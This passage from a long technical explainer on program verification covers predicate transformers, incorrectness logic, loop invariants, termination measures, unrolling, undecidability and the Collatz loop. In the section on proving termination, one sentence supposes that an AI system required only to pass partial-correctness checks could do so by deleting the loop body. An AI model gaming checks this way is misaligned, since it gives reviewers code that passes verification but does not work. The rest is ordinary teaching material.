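The owner's question also has a backward form. It uses a variant of the weakest precondition which contains every state from which C *can* finish in Q. Dijkstra's wp contains only the states from which C is *sure* to do so. Zhang and Kaminski prove that these two statements are equivalent:

- "can finish" wp(C, Q) implies P
- Q implies slp(C, P)

Each means that every run ending in Q started in P. The edited permission check can finish with access = 1 exactly when it starts in a state where "role = admin or debug = 1". That condition does not imply "role = admin", so the backward calculation also exposes the fault, in fewer steps.

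If a program makes no arbitrary choices, "can finish" and "is sure to finish" are the same. They differ if, for example, the outcome depends on which of two threads runs first. Suppose a permission check always admits administrators but sometimes admits guests as well. Dijkstra's wp for "access = 1" is "role = admin", because a guest is not sure to get access. Anyone who used it would wrongly approve the code. The "can finish" form includes the guests, so it reveals the fault.

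This pairing is compatible with Dijkstra and Scholten's proof that a program that can run forever has no strongest total postcondition. Their proof concerns "P implies wp(C, Q)", which means that P is enough to guarantee Q. Zhang and Kaminski use the reverse implication, "wp(C, Q) implies P", which means that P is necessary for Q. A program that never finishes satisfies this trivially.

The pairing requires the "can finish" form of wp. If Q1 and Q2 both imply slp(C, P), then so does "Q1 or Q2", so the pairing works only if every state in wp(C, Q1 or Q2) is also in wp(C, Q1) or wp(C, Q2). Dijkstra's wp lacks this property. For example, a program that tosses a coin is guaranteed to finish with heads or tails, but not guaranteed to finish with either one in particular. It *can* finish with either, so the "can finish" form avoids this problem.

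### Incorrectness logic

*Hoare-Like Triples and Kleene Algebras with Top and Tests* (2023) points out that incorrectness logic differs from partial correctness only in the direction of one implication. A claim in incorrectness logic is valid if Q implies sp(C, P), whereas partial correctness requires that sp(C, P) implies Q.

Edsko de Vries and Vasileios Koutavas introduced these claims in 2011 under the name "reverse Hoare logic". According to Verscht and Kaminski, de Vries and Koutavas thought of Q as a set of desirable results and wanted to prove that all of them could happen. Peter O'Hearn, whose name for the logic became the usual one, arrived at it in 2019 with the opposite purpose. He thought of Q as a set of errors, so a valid claim proves that a bug is real.

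We can use it to prove the fault in the edited permission check. Let P be "role ≠ admin" and Q be "access = 1, role = guest and debug = 1". The code can reach every state in Q from P, so the claim is valid. If we leave debug = 1 out of Q, the claim becomes false, because Q then includes states with access = 1 and debug = 0, which no guest can reach. A bug report written in this logic must therefore describe only bad states that can occur.

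Zhang and Kaminski replaced sp with slp in this definition and called the result *partial incorrectness*, meaning that Q implies slp(C, P). The owner's claim that access = 1 comes only from role = admin has this form. The name is unfortunate because the claim is a security guarantee, and Zhang and Kaminski concede that such names do not always fit. Cousot and colleagues had already studied the same relation in 2013 and used a clearer name, calling P a *necessary precondition* for Q.

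"Partial" means that the claim also holds if C never reaches Q. Replacing the permission check with `access := 0` would lock everyone out and still satisfy the owner's claim, and so would replacing it with an infinite loop. Verscht and Kaminski note that adding a proof that C can reach every state in Q turns partial incorrectness into incorrectness, much as adding a termination proof turns partial correctness into total correctness. For a permission check, it is more useful to add a separate claim that administrators do get access.

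The table shows which implication defines each kind of claim, with an example for the permission check.

| Implication | Kind of claim | Example | Original code | Edited code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P implies wp(C, Q) | total correctness | an administrator always gets access | true | true |
| P implies wlp(C, Q), or sp(C, P) implies Q | partial correctness | a run that starts without an administrator never ends with access | true | false |
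| Q implies sp(C, P) | incorrectness | a guest can get access when debug = 1 | false | true |
| Q implies slp(C, P), or "can finish" wp(C, Q) implies P | partial incorrectness | every run that ends with access started with an administrator | true | false |

The partial correctness and partial incorrectness examples are the same claim in two forms, so they have the same truth values.

### Sixteen logics

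Verscht and Kaminski extended this scheme to cover every combination of three choices. A calculation can run backwards or forwards, include or exclude the liberal cases, and require something of some runs or of all runs. For each of the eight resulting calculations, we can ask whether its result implies a given condition or the condition implies the result, which makes 16 logics. Some are familiar, such as Hoare's, and others had not been described before.

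One of the new ones combines sp and slp. The states in both are those that C can reach, but only from P. Verscht and Kaminski suggest using this to limit the damage from a known bug. For example, if a login program can reach an error state only after someone enters a wrong password, the bug may be less serious.

A third combination that could be called slp contains the unreachable states and every state that C can reach from *at least one* state in P. This version is too weak for the permission check. After the edit that begins with `role := admin`, it would include the state with role = admin and access = 1 because that state can come from an administrator, even though it can also come from a guest.

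Many of the 16 logics coincide for simple programs. The permission check always finishes and makes no arbitrary choices, so wp, wlp and the "can finish" form all give the same answer. The forward calculations still differ because the code overwrites the old value of access, so several starting states lead to the same final state, and because the code can never reach some states, such as access = 7.

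Forward and backward reasoning are not fully symmetric either. According to Verscht and Kaminski, this is because a program that makes arbitrary choices may either finish or run for ever from the same starting state, whereas a final state cannot be both reachable and unreachable. As a result, sp and slp together determine which states C can reach only from P, but "can finish" wp and wlp together do not determine Dijkstra's wp. They give the same result for a program that is sure to finish in Q and one that may finish in Q or hang.

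### What people have used slp for

Zhang and Kaminski were mainly interested in how programs leak secrets. They generalised both calculations from conditions to numbers. Given a final state, their sp is the largest value that some quantity could have had at the start, and their slp is the smallest (strictly, the least upper and greatest lower bounds). In one example, `if hi > 7 then lo := 99 else lo := 80`, hi is secret and anybody can see lo. The two calculations show that someone who sees 99 learns that hi is greater than 7, and someone who sees 80 learns that it is at most 7. The permission check is similar, since it concerns what access = 1 reveals about the start of the run.

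Another of the paper's examples has a loop: `hi := hi + 5; while lo < hi do lo := lo + 1`. Someone who sees the final value of lo learns that hi was originally at most that value minus 5. The loop never changes hi, so the forward calculations stop changing after two rounds and need no invariant. The backward calculation of wp for the same question adds cases without end, and somebody has to spot the pattern. So although the two directions can express the same claims, one can be much easier to carry out. This loop is a favourable case because the quantity of interest stays fixed.

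Later work has been mostly theoretical. *Total Outcome Logic* (2024) places slp in a cube of program logics and credits its pairing with wp to Cousot and also to Zhang and Kaminski. *Partial Incorrectness Logic* (2025) uses slp to split incorrectness into two parts and describes slp as "much less investigated" than sp. *A Taxonomy of Predicate Transformer Monads for Specifying Monadic Programs* (2026) uses "total" and "partial" to distinguish the two kinds of strongest postcondition, where the partial kind includes outputs that no starting state produces.

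*Access Hoare Logic* (2025), the work closest to the permission check, works backwards instead of using slp. It defines a *strongest precondition*, the narrowest condition that must have held at the start if a run ends with access. For programs that finish on every input, this is the same as the weakest precondition of ordinary Hoare logic. For the edited permission check, both are "role = admin or debug = 1", so a reviewer who calculated either one would see the debug exception written out.

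## A loop that adds numbers

The sorting routine and the permission check both run a fixed number of steps, so the rules can work through them one statement at a time. The next program is no longer than they are, but the number of steps it takes depends on its input:

`i := 0; s := 0; while i < n do (i := i + 1; s := s + i)`

For any n ≥ 0, the loop adds the numbers from 1 to n and stores the total in s. The goal Q is s = n(n + 1)/2, the usual formula for that total.

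### Working forwards without end

We start from n ≥ 0. After the first two assignments, the strongest postcondition (sp) is "n ≥ 0 and i = 0 and s = 0". The loop now either stops or makes a pass, so we can treat its test as a branch. It stops if 0 < n is false, which leaves only n = 0. Otherwise n is at least 1, and one pass gives i = 1 and s = 1. The same test comes round again, and this time the loop stops if n = 1. Carrying on like this gives the final states:

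- n = 0 and s = 0
- n = 1 and s = 1
- n = 2 and s = 3
- n = 3 and s = 6

and so on, with i = n each time. Every line took a finite calculation, but there is no last line. The strongest postcondition is the whole list joined by "or", and the rules never finish writing it. In the seventh week of a verification course, the University of Washington's *Theory* notes give an sp rule for every other kind of statement. For `while` they have only a comment that these rules produce no finite formula.

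A reader may recognise the numbers in the list and write "n ≥ 0 and i = n and s = n(n + 1)/2". This formula is finite and correct, but it is a guess from four cases and still needs a proof.

### What a loop means

The endless list does have an exact definition. Let P be the condition before the loop and B the loop's test, and let Y be the set of all states in which the program can arrive at the test. It can arrive there from the code above the loop, or by making a pass from a state in Y where B is true. So

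Y = P or sp(body, B and Y).

Y is on both sides of this equation, so we have to solve for it. A solution is called a *fixed point* because putting it into the right-hand side gives the same set back.

The equation has more than one solution. For example, when n = 5, no run reaches the state i = 0, s = 7. One pass would lead to that state from i = −1, s = 7, which one pass would reach from i = −2, s = 8, and so on backwards forever. If we add this chain to Y, along with the states that follow from it, the equation still holds, since every added state has a predecessor in the set. But no run can enter a chain that has no beginning. We therefore want the smallest solution, the *least fixed point*, which contains only the states the equation requires. The strongest postcondition of the loop is the part of this solution where B is false.

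The backward equation concerns states from which all will be well. Call that set X. A state belongs to X if the loop stops there with Q true, or if the loop continues and one pass leads to another state in X:

X = (not B and Q) or (B and wp(body, X)).

The weakest precondition (wp) is the least solution of the loop's equation. The weakest liberal precondition (wlp) is the greatest solution of the same equation with wlp in place of wp. Gordon's loop `while x ≠ 0 do x := x − 2` shows why they differ. If Q is x = 0 and X is a solution, then 0 is in X, and any other x is in X exactly when x − 2 is. So 2, 4, 6 and so on must be in X. But 3 is in X if 1 is, 1 is in X if −1 is, and this continues without reaching a number known to be in or out. The equation leaves undecided exactly those numbers from which the loop runs forever. The least solution excludes them and the greatest includes them, which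 agrees with the definitions of wp and wlp.

Zhang and Kaminski define all four calculations for loops in this way:

| Calculation | Equation | Solution to take | Result for the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| sp | Y = P or sp(body, B and Y) | least | Y and not B |
| slp | Y = P and slp(body, Y or not B) | greatest | Y or B |
| wp | X = (not B and Q) or (B and wp(body, X)) | least | X |
| wlp | X = (not B and Q) or (B and wlp(body, X)) | greatest | X |

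Their wp is the "can finish in Q" form, which makes no difference to a loop without arbitrary choices.

They also show how to approach each solution in rounds. We start with the empty set for a least fixed point, or the set of all states for a greatest one, and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round corresponds to allowing the loop one more pass. Sometimes the calculation finishes because the rounds stop changing, as they did after two rounds for the loop in Zhang and Kaminski's example about secrets. For the adding loop they never stop changing, so the definition is still exact but no longer gives a procedure that ends. Working backwards from the goal, after one round we know that the program is right for n = 0, after two rounds we know it for n = 0 and n = 1, and no number of rounds covers every n.

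### The invariant rule

The way out is to stop asking for Y exactly. A *loop invariant* is a condition I that is true when the program reaches the loop and that every pass keeps true. University of Maryland's *Hoare Logic* (2026) sets out the three checks that make an invariant into a proof of {P} loop {Q}:

- **Entry:** P implies I.
- **Preservation:** {I and B} body {I}.
- **Exit:** "I and not B" implies Q.

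The rule works because the states the loop can reach form a least fixed point. Any set that contains all the starting states, and that no pass leads out of, therefore contains every state the loop can reach. The set may also contain states the loop can't reach, as long as the exit check still succeeds.

For the adding loop, let I be "s = i(i + 1)/2 and 0 ≤ i ≤ n".

On entry to the loop, i = 0, s = 0 and n ≥ 0, so i(i + 1)/2 = 0 = s and 0 ≤ i ≤ n.

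*Preservation.* We work backwards through the body from I. The last assignment replaces s with s + i, and the one before it replaces i with i + 1, which gives

s + i + 1 = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2 and 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n.

This has to follow from I and i < n. Adding i + 1 to both sides of s = i(i + 1)/2 gives the equation. The range follows because i is at least 0 and is a whole number below n, so it is at most n − 1.

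When the loop exits, i ≤ n holds and i < n is false, so i = n. Substituting n for i in s = i(i + 1)/2 gives the goal, s = n(n + 1)/2.

That covers every n. It also confirms the guess from the list, since this I is the least fixed point.

The calculation did not produce the invariant I, however. University of Strathclyde's *Hoare Logic for Loops* gives a rule of thumb for simple counting loops, which is to replace the final value in the postcondition with the counter. Here that turns s = n(n + 1)/2 into s = i(i + 1)/2, and we also need i ≤ n to pass the exit check. According to the same notes, finding an invariant can be very hard in general. Language models can now propose candidates, but for some loops even a good search fails to find an invariant that works.

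### Invariants that fail

The weaker condition "s ≥ i and 0 ≤ i ≤ n" holds on entry. A pass keeps it true, because it adds i + 1 to a total that was not negative, so the new s is at least the new i. (Without 0 ≤ i this would fail: from i = −5 and s = −5, one pass gives i = −4 and s = −9.) But the exit check gives only s ≥ n. This allows the state n = 2, i = 2, s = 5, which the program never produces, while the goal requires s = 3.

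The condition "s ≠ 4" is true at the loop test in every run, because the totals are 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, but it fails the preservation check. From i = 0 and s = 3, with n at least 1, one pass gives i = 1 and s = 4. No run has i = 0 and s = 3 together, but the check covers every state in which s ≠ 4 and i < n, whether or not a run can reach it. The University of Washington's *Theory* notes for week 8 call this the "true-but-not-inductive trap".

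We can fix this by strengthening the invariant. If we add s = i(i + 1)/2 and 0 ≤ i to it, each pass keeps it true, and s ≠ 4 follows because no whole number i makes i(i + 1)/2 equal to 4. A stronger claim can be easier to prove than a weaker one because we can assume more at the start of each pass. The same is true in other proofs by induction, since the invariant rule is in effect an induction on the number of passes.

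A failed check can therefore mean either that the code is wrong or that the invariant is too weak, and the solver's output looks much the same in both cases. Suppose an AI system reverses the two assignments in the body, so that s increases before i does. The program now adds the numbers from 0 to n − 1. With the original invariant, preservation fails at n = 1, i = 0, s = 0. Every run with n = 1 starts in this state, and the program returns 0 instead of 1. When the solver checks "s ≠ 4" on the original code, it might return n = 1, i = 0, s = 3, which no run reaches. A person or another tool has to determine whether a run can reach the reported state. Here, running the program on n = 1 is enough.

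The week 8 exercises in the University of Washington's *Practice* include both kinds of failure for a similar summing loop. When the body added 1 too much on each pass, only preservation failed, at a state that a real run reaches. When the code was right but the invariant gave only the range of i, only the exit check failed. The solver Z3 returned i = 6, n = 6 and s = 16, although the program's total for that input is 15.

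### Cutting the loop

Once it has an invariant, a tool no longer has to treat the loop as a loop. It can cut the program at the loop's test and check the pieces separately:

| Piece | Known before | To prove after |
|---|---|---|
| `i := 0; s := 0` | n ≥ 0 | I |
| `i := i + 1; s := s + i` | I and i < n | I |
| no code | I and not i < n | Q |

Each piece is loop-free, so the rules for assignments, sequences and branches reduce it to a formula. There are three formulas however many passes the loop makes. They contain the product of i and i + 1, so there is no general guarantee that a solver can decide them, but Z3 proved the corresponding formulas for the University of Washington's loop.

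To make the cut, the course's tool gives i and s arbitrary values and keeps only the combinations that satisfy I. These combinations represent an arbitrary pass through the loop. The loop does not change n, so whatever we knew about n before the loop still holds afterwards. We lose everything we knew about i and s unless I includes it, so a weak invariant can make correct code fail verification.

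Recursion needs the same treatment, because a function that calls itself also has an unlimited number of paths. Oh (2026), in lecture notes on program verification, cuts those paths by using the function's specification in place of the recursive call. Suppose sum(n) returns 0 if n is 0 and otherwise returns n + sum(n − 1). To prove that it returns n(n + 1)/2, we assume that the inner call returns (n − 1)n/2, and adding n gives the required total. With this assumption, we can treat the function as loop-free in the proof.

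### Proving that it stops

The three checks prove only partial correctness, so they would succeed even if somebody deleted the body of the loop. An empty body keeps any invariant true, and the exit check does not involve the body. The resulting program gives the right answer for n = 0 and hangs for every other n. According to the University of Strathclyde, this trick works on all of its example programs. An AI system that had to pass only these checks could do so with a useless loop.

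We can rule this out with a *termination measure*, a whole-number quantity that cannot fall below zero while the loop is running and that gets smaller on every pass. It is a version of the decreasing quantity that Turing asked for in 1949. For the adding loop, n − i works. It is at least 1 while i < n, and it falls by 1 on each pass because i rises by 1 and n doesn't change. It starts at n, so the loop makes exactly n passes. With the empty body, n − i never falls, so the check correctly fails.

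Strathclyde's summing loop continues while i ≠ n instead of while i < n. This makes the exit check easier, because the loop can only stop when i = n, so the invariant does not need a range for i. But if n is −1, i counts up from 0 and never equals n. The proof of partial correctness remains valid for negative n because it only covers runs that terminate, and none of these do.

On December 31, 2008, every 30GB Zune, a media player made by Microsoft, froze for 24 hours because a value that a loop should have decreased stayed the same. The week 7 exercises in the University of Washington's *Practice* reconstruct the fault. To work out the year, the firmware kept subtracting the length of a year from a count of days while the count was above 365. In a leap year it subtracted 366, but only if the count was above 366. On the last day of a leap year the count was 366, so the loop kept running without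 changing it. The count of days is the natural measure, and checking that each pass lowers it exposes the fault. The check needs no loop, because it only saves the old count, runs the body once, and compares the new count with the old.

### What unrolling can show

Finding an invariant takes work, and many tools avoid it by *unrolling* the loop, which means replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body, each inside an `if` with the loop's test. With three copies, the adding program covers n = 0, 1, 2 and 3. For larger n, the run reaches the end of the last copy with i < n still true, and the tool reports no result for it.

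University of Washington unrolled its summing loop to depths from 0 to 8. At depth 8 there were ten paths. Nine finished with the right total, and the tenth stood for all the longer runs. The version that adds 1 too much showed its fault at depth 1, with n = 1. Unlike the states that come out of a failed invariant check, a fault found this way is always real, because every finished path through the copies is a run of the original program. (This assumes that the tool's arithmetic matches the machine's.)

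Finding no fault is much weaker evidence. Suppose the adding program uses signed 32-bit integers, which go up to 2,147,483,647 and then wrap round to negative numbers, and the claim to check is s ≥ 0. The total for n = 65,535 is 2,147,450,880, which fits, but at n = 65,536 the total is too large and s ends up negative. Unrolling the loop to depth 1,000, or even 60,000, finds nothing wrong. The proof by invariant covers every n, but it used the unlimited integers of mathematics, so it would not have revealed this fault either. Repeating the proof with 32-bit arithmetic would expose the problem in the preservation check.

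An unrolling can sometimes be a proof. If we know that n ≤ 5, five copies of the body are enough, because no input makes the loop run more than five times. CBMC, a checker for C programs, checks that there are enough copies by adding a claim at the end of the last one that the loop's test is now false. If that claim holds for every input, the unrolling has covered every run. This method suits firmware, or a parser that accepts messages of limited length. It never works for the adding loop with unlimited n, because n = k + 1 always needs more than k copies.

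Unrolling the loop gives a set of final states that may be smaller than the strongest postcondition, and an invariant gives one that may be larger. If the smaller set contains a bad state, the program has a bug. If the larger set contains none, the program has no bug of that kind. If bad states appear only in the larger set, we need a deeper unrolling or a better invariant to decide whether the program has a bug.

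### How much AI-written code has loops?

If most AI-written functions contained no loops or recursion, the mechanical calculation would cover most of the verification work, and invariants would be a problem only for the rest. No known study reports the share of AI-written functions without loops or recursion, though several measure something close to it.

*FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026), a paper on checking large systems against specifications written in English, reports that 98% of the functions in VerusBench have loops. VerusBench is a benchmark for tools that verify Rust programs, and functions without loops would be a poor test of such tools, so the figure doesn't show how common loops are in ordinary code. The paper also says that loops whose number of passes nobody can determine in advance are common in systems software, but it gives no count.

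In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) studied changes to production code at Google from April 2025 to April 2026. AI-generated C++ contained loops at about twice the rate of human-written C++ and called the standard library much less often. The typical function was short, with a median of 11 lines for AI and 15 for humans. The median "complexity" was 3 for both, and the lowest quarter of functions scored 1 or less. The paper does not define complexity, but if it is the usual measure, which starts at 1 and adds 1 for each decision, then at least a quarter of the functions had no branches or loops. The functions that scored higher may have had branches, loops or both.

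Other comparisons have had mixed results. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that AI-written functions in Python, Java and C were about half as long as human ones and branched much less. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked at code that developers had kept. It used comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" to identify 36,855 pieces of likely AI-written code, mostly functions, and matched them with older human code from the same projects. It counted loops and recursion, among other features, and found small structural differences. But even an average number of loops per function would not show how many functions have no loops.

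A count of loops in the source text would also miss some. In Python, `s = sum(range(1, n + 1))` does the same job as the adding loop without a visible loop. Sorting a list, comparing two strings and searching a text all involve loops inside a library. To verify a function that calls library routines, we need a specification of each routine and a proof that the routine meets it. That proof needs invariants, but every caller can reuse it. The Google finding therefore has some practical importance, because when an AI system writes out a loop where a programmer would have called the library, the verifier needs a new invariant for a problem that a single library proof could have settled.

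Some visible loops are no obstacle, however. A loop over the seven days of the week unrolls completely, and so does code that tries a failed network request at most three times. Code that retries until the request succeeds has no such limit. Whether it stops depends on the network, so no measure calculated from the program's own variables will prove that it does.

Wellesley College's *Symbolic execution* uses a server that is always waiting for connections as its example of a loop that path-by-path analysis can't handle. The main loop of such a server never finishes, by design, so every Hoare triple about it is true, whatever the server does. The useful claims are about what the server does while it runs, such as "no reply ever contains another user's data". To prove one, we have to write it into the loop's invariant or check it inside the body on every pass.

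## Where the weakest-precondition calculus fails

Every loop has a weakest precondition, however hard the loop is to analyse. The wp of a loop is the least solution of X = (not B and Q) or (B and wp(body, X)), and the right-hand side never shrinks when X grows. The Knaster-Tarski theorem, the starting point of *An abstract fixed-point theorem for Horn formula equations* (Hetzl and Kloibhofer, 2025), guarantees a least solution for every equation of this kind. That solution is the intersection of all sets X that contain the right-hand side evaluated at X. The dual argument gives the greatest solutions used to define wlp and slp.

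Each pair of program and goal has exactly one correct wp, but we may be unable to calculate it, write it down, find out which states are in it, or reach it by allowing the loop more and more passes.

### No algorithm for every program

No state satisfies "false", so the triple {true} C {false} holds exactly when C never finishes, whatever state it starts in. A tool that could decide every triple could also decide whether a program ever stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

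His argument carries over to triples directly. Suppose somebody has written a routine `never(C)` that always stops, and returns "yes" if {true} C {false} holds and "no" if it doesn't. We can then write this program and call it Z:

`if never(Z) = yes then stop else (while true do skip)`

`skip` does nothing, and a program can obtain its own text by a standard trick. If `never(Z)` returns "yes", then Z stops, so the triple for Z is false. If it returns "no", then Z runs forever, so the triple is true. The routine is wrong about Z either way, so it can't exist.

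False triples of this form are easier to deal with than true ones. If {true} C {false} is false, then some run of C finishes, and we will find one if we try all the starting states for longer and longer. For example, this loop looks for three integers whose cubes add up to 42:

`k := 0; while no x, y, z from −k to k have x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 do k := k + 1`

The triple {true} search {false} is false, because the search stops once it reaches the solution that Booker and Sutherland found.

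No similar procedure can confirm all the true triples. If one existed, we could run it alongside the search for a finishing run, and one of the two would always answer. Together they would form the routine that Z rules out. So any verifier that never approves a false triple will also never approve some true ones.

Even very simple loops can cause the problem. In *Loop Termination and Generalized Collatz Sequences*, Carelli (2026) sets out where the boundary lies. If a loop has a linear test and its body makes a single linear update to the variables, as in the adding loop, an algorithm can decide whether it finishes from all starting values. But if the body uses a linear test to choose between two linear updates, no algorithm can decide this for all such loops, because they can imitate a general-purpose computer.

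Working forwards doesn't avoid undecidability. The set sp(C, true) contains the final states C can reach, so it is empty exactly when C never finishes from any initial state. The set slp(C, false) contains the states C cannot reach, so it contains every state in exactly the same case. An algorithm that could check either condition for all programs would solve the halting problem.

### No formula in the chosen language

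The next program multiplies x by y twice, using only addition:

`r1 := 0; i := 0; while i < y do (r1 := r1 + x; i := i + 1);`

`r2 := 0; j := 0; while j < x do (r2 := r2 + y; j := j + 1)`

The precondition is that x and y are not negative. The first loop adds x a total of y times, and the second adds y a total of x times, so the goal, r1 = r2, holds at the end. The program, precondition and goal use only addition and comparison. It would be convenient to keep the whole proof in that language, because Presburger showed that an algorithm can decide every formula in it.

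The proof needs a condition M that holds between the two loops. Forward reasoning shows that the first loop can end in any state where r1 = x·y and i = y, so M must include all of these states. Backward reasoning shows that the goal will hold only if r1 is already x·y, because the second loop sets r2 to x·y and doesn't change r1. M must therefore exclude every state where x and y are non-negative and r1 ≠ x·y. So for non-negative x and y, M must be equivalent to r1 = x·y whenever i = y.

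No formula built from addition and comparison has this meaning. *Non-Definability of Reachability in Büchi Arithmetic* (Dhiman and Pandey, 2026) cites a theorem of Ginsburg and Spanier that describes the sets such formulas can define. The definable sets of natural numbers are those that repeat with a fixed period from some point on, such as the even numbers. If there were a formula for M, we could set y and i equal to x, and the possible values of r1 would be the squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The gaps between squares keep growing (1, 3, 5, 7 and so on), so the squares never become periodic. The triple is therefore true but can't be proved with Hoare's rules in this language.

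A strongest postcondition that the language can't express is not always a problem. Consider

`x := 2; while n > 0 do (x := x + x; n := n − 1)`

which can end with x equal to any power of two. Hetzl and Kloibhofer use the same set of numbers as an example, and addition alone cannot define it. But if the goal is only x ≠ 3, the weaker invariant "x is even" is enough, and we can write that as "for some y, x = y + y". The multiplying program allows no such way round, because the second loop needs everything that the first one establishes.

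If we add multiplication to the language, we can write M, as well as the wlp of every other loop of this kind, including loops that calculate powers or factorials. We do this with Kurt Gödel's method for storing a list of any length in two numbers, a and b. The items in the list are the remainders when we divide a by 1 + b, 1 + 2b, 1 + 3b and so on. If a = 66 and b = 2, the divisors are 3, 5 and 7 and the remainders are 0, 1 and 3, which are the first three totals in the adding loop. Every finite list of natural numbers has a pair like this. A formula can therefore describe a whole run of a loop, and wlp(loop, Q) becomes "every coded run that starts in the current state and finishes ends in a state satisfying Q".

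Stephen Cook's *relative completeness* theorem of 1978 builds on this. It states that if the language can express the wlp of every program, then every true triple has a proof from Hoare's rules and true statements in the language. For a loop, the proof uses wlp(loop, Q) itself as the invariant:

- **Entry:** P implies wlp(loop, Q), because the triple is true.
- **Preservation:** if all the runs from a state that finish do so in Q, the same is true after one more pass.
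- **Exit:** if the loop's test is false, the loop stops at once, so Q must already hold.

Cook's theorem proves only relative completeness. It assumes that we can use every true statement of arithmetic, and it follows from Gödel's work that no algorithm can list them all. If A is any statement about numbers, {true} `x := x` {A} is true exactly when A is, so a complete method for proving triples would also be a complete method for proving arithmetic. Cook's theorem does show that the rules for loops add no further gap, so when a true triple has no proof, it is because we can't prove some fact about numbers. But Edmund Clarke showed in 1979 that no reasonable set of Hoare-style rules is complete in Cook's sense for languages with certain combinations of features, including recursive procedures that take other procedures as arguments.

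Hetzl and Kloibhofer avoid needing an expressive language by adding to the logic an operator that means "the least solution of this equation". Every program then has a formula for its weakest precondition and one for its strongest postcondition. But these formulas mostly restate the loop's equation, and someone still has to prove properties of its solution.

The forward calculations have the same problem with expressiveness and the same remedy. The strongest postcondition of the first multiplying loop contains r1 = x·y, so a language with addition but no multiplication can't express it. Since slp(C, P) = ¬sp(C, ¬P), any language that has negation and can express every sp can also express every slp.

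### Nobody knows which starts finish

The third program has one variable, which starts as a positive integer:

`while x ≠ 1 do if x is even then x := x / 2 else x := (3x + 1) / 2`

Starting from 7, the loop goes through 11, 17, 26, 13, 20, 10, 5, 8, 4 and 2 to 1. Nearby numbers can behave very differently. Starting from 26, the loop reaches 1 in 8 passes, but from 27 it takes 70 passes and the value climbs as high as 4,616. The *Collatz conjecture*, which dates from the 1930s, is that every positive integer reaches 1.

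If the goal is x = 1, wlp contains every state. The loop can only stop when x = 1, so we can prove this with "true" as the invariant, without knowing anything about the sequence.

wp is the set of starting numbers that reach 1. We can build it up in rounds from the loop's equation. The first round gives 1, the next adds 2, then 4, then 8, then 5 and 16, then 3, 10 and 32. Each number that reaches 1 turns up after finitely many rounds, so the set is perfectly well defined. But nobody knows whether it contains all the positive integers. Looking for a termination measure leads back to the same question. The number of passes still to go would do, but only if we knew it was finite.

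The conjecture was still open in late 2026. Verger-Gaugry writes in *Divergent Trajectories in the 3x+1 Problem and a S-Units Equation* (November 13, 2026) that it is not known whether the numbers can grow without limit from some start. Computer searches have confirmed the conjecture for every start up to 2.36 × 10²¹. In September 2026 ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematics, released a Lean-checked proof by Lech Mazur that some fixed fraction of all starting numbers n reach 1 in at most 10.46 ln(n) steps, counting each tripling and halving separately.

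For a few days that summer, there was also a machine-checked "disproof", which Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance and published on July 25. According to the Lean team's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which makes the final check of every proof. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows, and the team had a fix ready an hour after he reported the bug. A separate checker called nanoda did not have this bug, according to the release notes from Lean (2026).

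The Collatz conjecture is open, but mathematicians have settled some questions about generalised versions of it. *Undecidable problems* (2012) describes the general form, in which we choose a number m and a linear rule for each possible remainder on division by m, and ask whether every positive integer reaches 1. The ordinary Collatz loop has m = 2. John Conway proved in 1972 that a related problem is undecidable. In the version given in Lagarias's annotated bibliography of the 3x+1 problem, the input is a number n and a set of rules that only multiply, and the question is whether the sequence that starts from 2ⁿ ever reaches another power of two. The bibliography also covers a 2007 result by Kurtz and Simon, who showed that deciding whether every start reaches 1, for an arbitrary set of rules, is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program finishes on every input. No procedure can confirm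 all the "yes" answers to questions this hard, or all the "no" answers.

These proofs work by turning programs into Collatz-like rules, and they apply to the whole family of such rules. They don't show that the original conjecture is undecidable. No single yes-or-no question is undecidable in that sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. The danger is that the usual axioms of mathematics might not settle the conjecture. Lagarias's *The 3x+1 Problem* (2021) suggests only that the problem "could be close to the unsolvability threshold".

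We can prove things about some loops that closely resemble this one. Vasilyev (2026), in *Up or down at every integer*, changes the rule for numbers that leave a remainder of 9 or 15 on division by 16, so that they go down to (x + 1)/2 instead of up. This affects an eighth of all integers, and every start then provably reaches 1. With a more careful choice of numbers, it is enough to change the rule for only 4.3% of the integers. Changing the rule for only finitely many numbers never settles whether some start grows forever.

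Other open cases look even simpler. Carelli gives the rule x := ⌊4x/3⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. As a program, this is

`while x is not a multiple of 3 do x := ⌊4x/3⌋`

Nobody has proved that the loop terminates from every x ≥ 3. Carelli shows that an algorithm that decides termination for all one-variable loops defined by linear inequalities would settle this case and many like it.

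Dhiman and Pandey connect the Collatz loop to the problem of expressiveness. They prove that the relation "z occurs in the sequence that starts from x" has no formula in the version of Büchi arithmetic for this map, a language with addition and a function that gives the largest power of 3 dividing a number. If the language could express the relation, it could also define the powers of two, because they are the numbers that reach 1 without meeting any other odd number on the way. A theorem of Alan Cobham rules that out. The proof works whether or not the Collatz conjecture is true, so even if wp turns out to be simply "x ≥ 1", the language cannot express which numbers lead to which.

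The strongest postcondition of the loop from "x ≥ 1" is easy to find. It is x = 1, since the run from 1 stops there immediately. This doesn't show whether the loop terminates from other starts, because sp leaves out runs that never finish, and there is no strongest total postcondition that would account for them. Finding the strongest postcondition for a single start n requires knowing whether n reaches 1, because sp(loop, x = n) is "x = 1" if it does and "false" if it doesn't. Similarly, slp(loop, x ≠ 27) leaves out the state x = 1 because 27 reaches 1. For a number n that isn't known to reach 1, we can't say whether slp(loop, x ≠ n) contains x = 1.

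### Unlimited choice

In the last program, every run finishes, and the proof is short:

`while x ≠ 0 do if x < 0 then x := any natural number else x := x − 1`

If x starts at 5, the loop makes five passes. If x starts at −1, the first pass sets it to some natural number k, and k more passes bring it down to 0. So wp(loop, x = 0) is the set of all integers.

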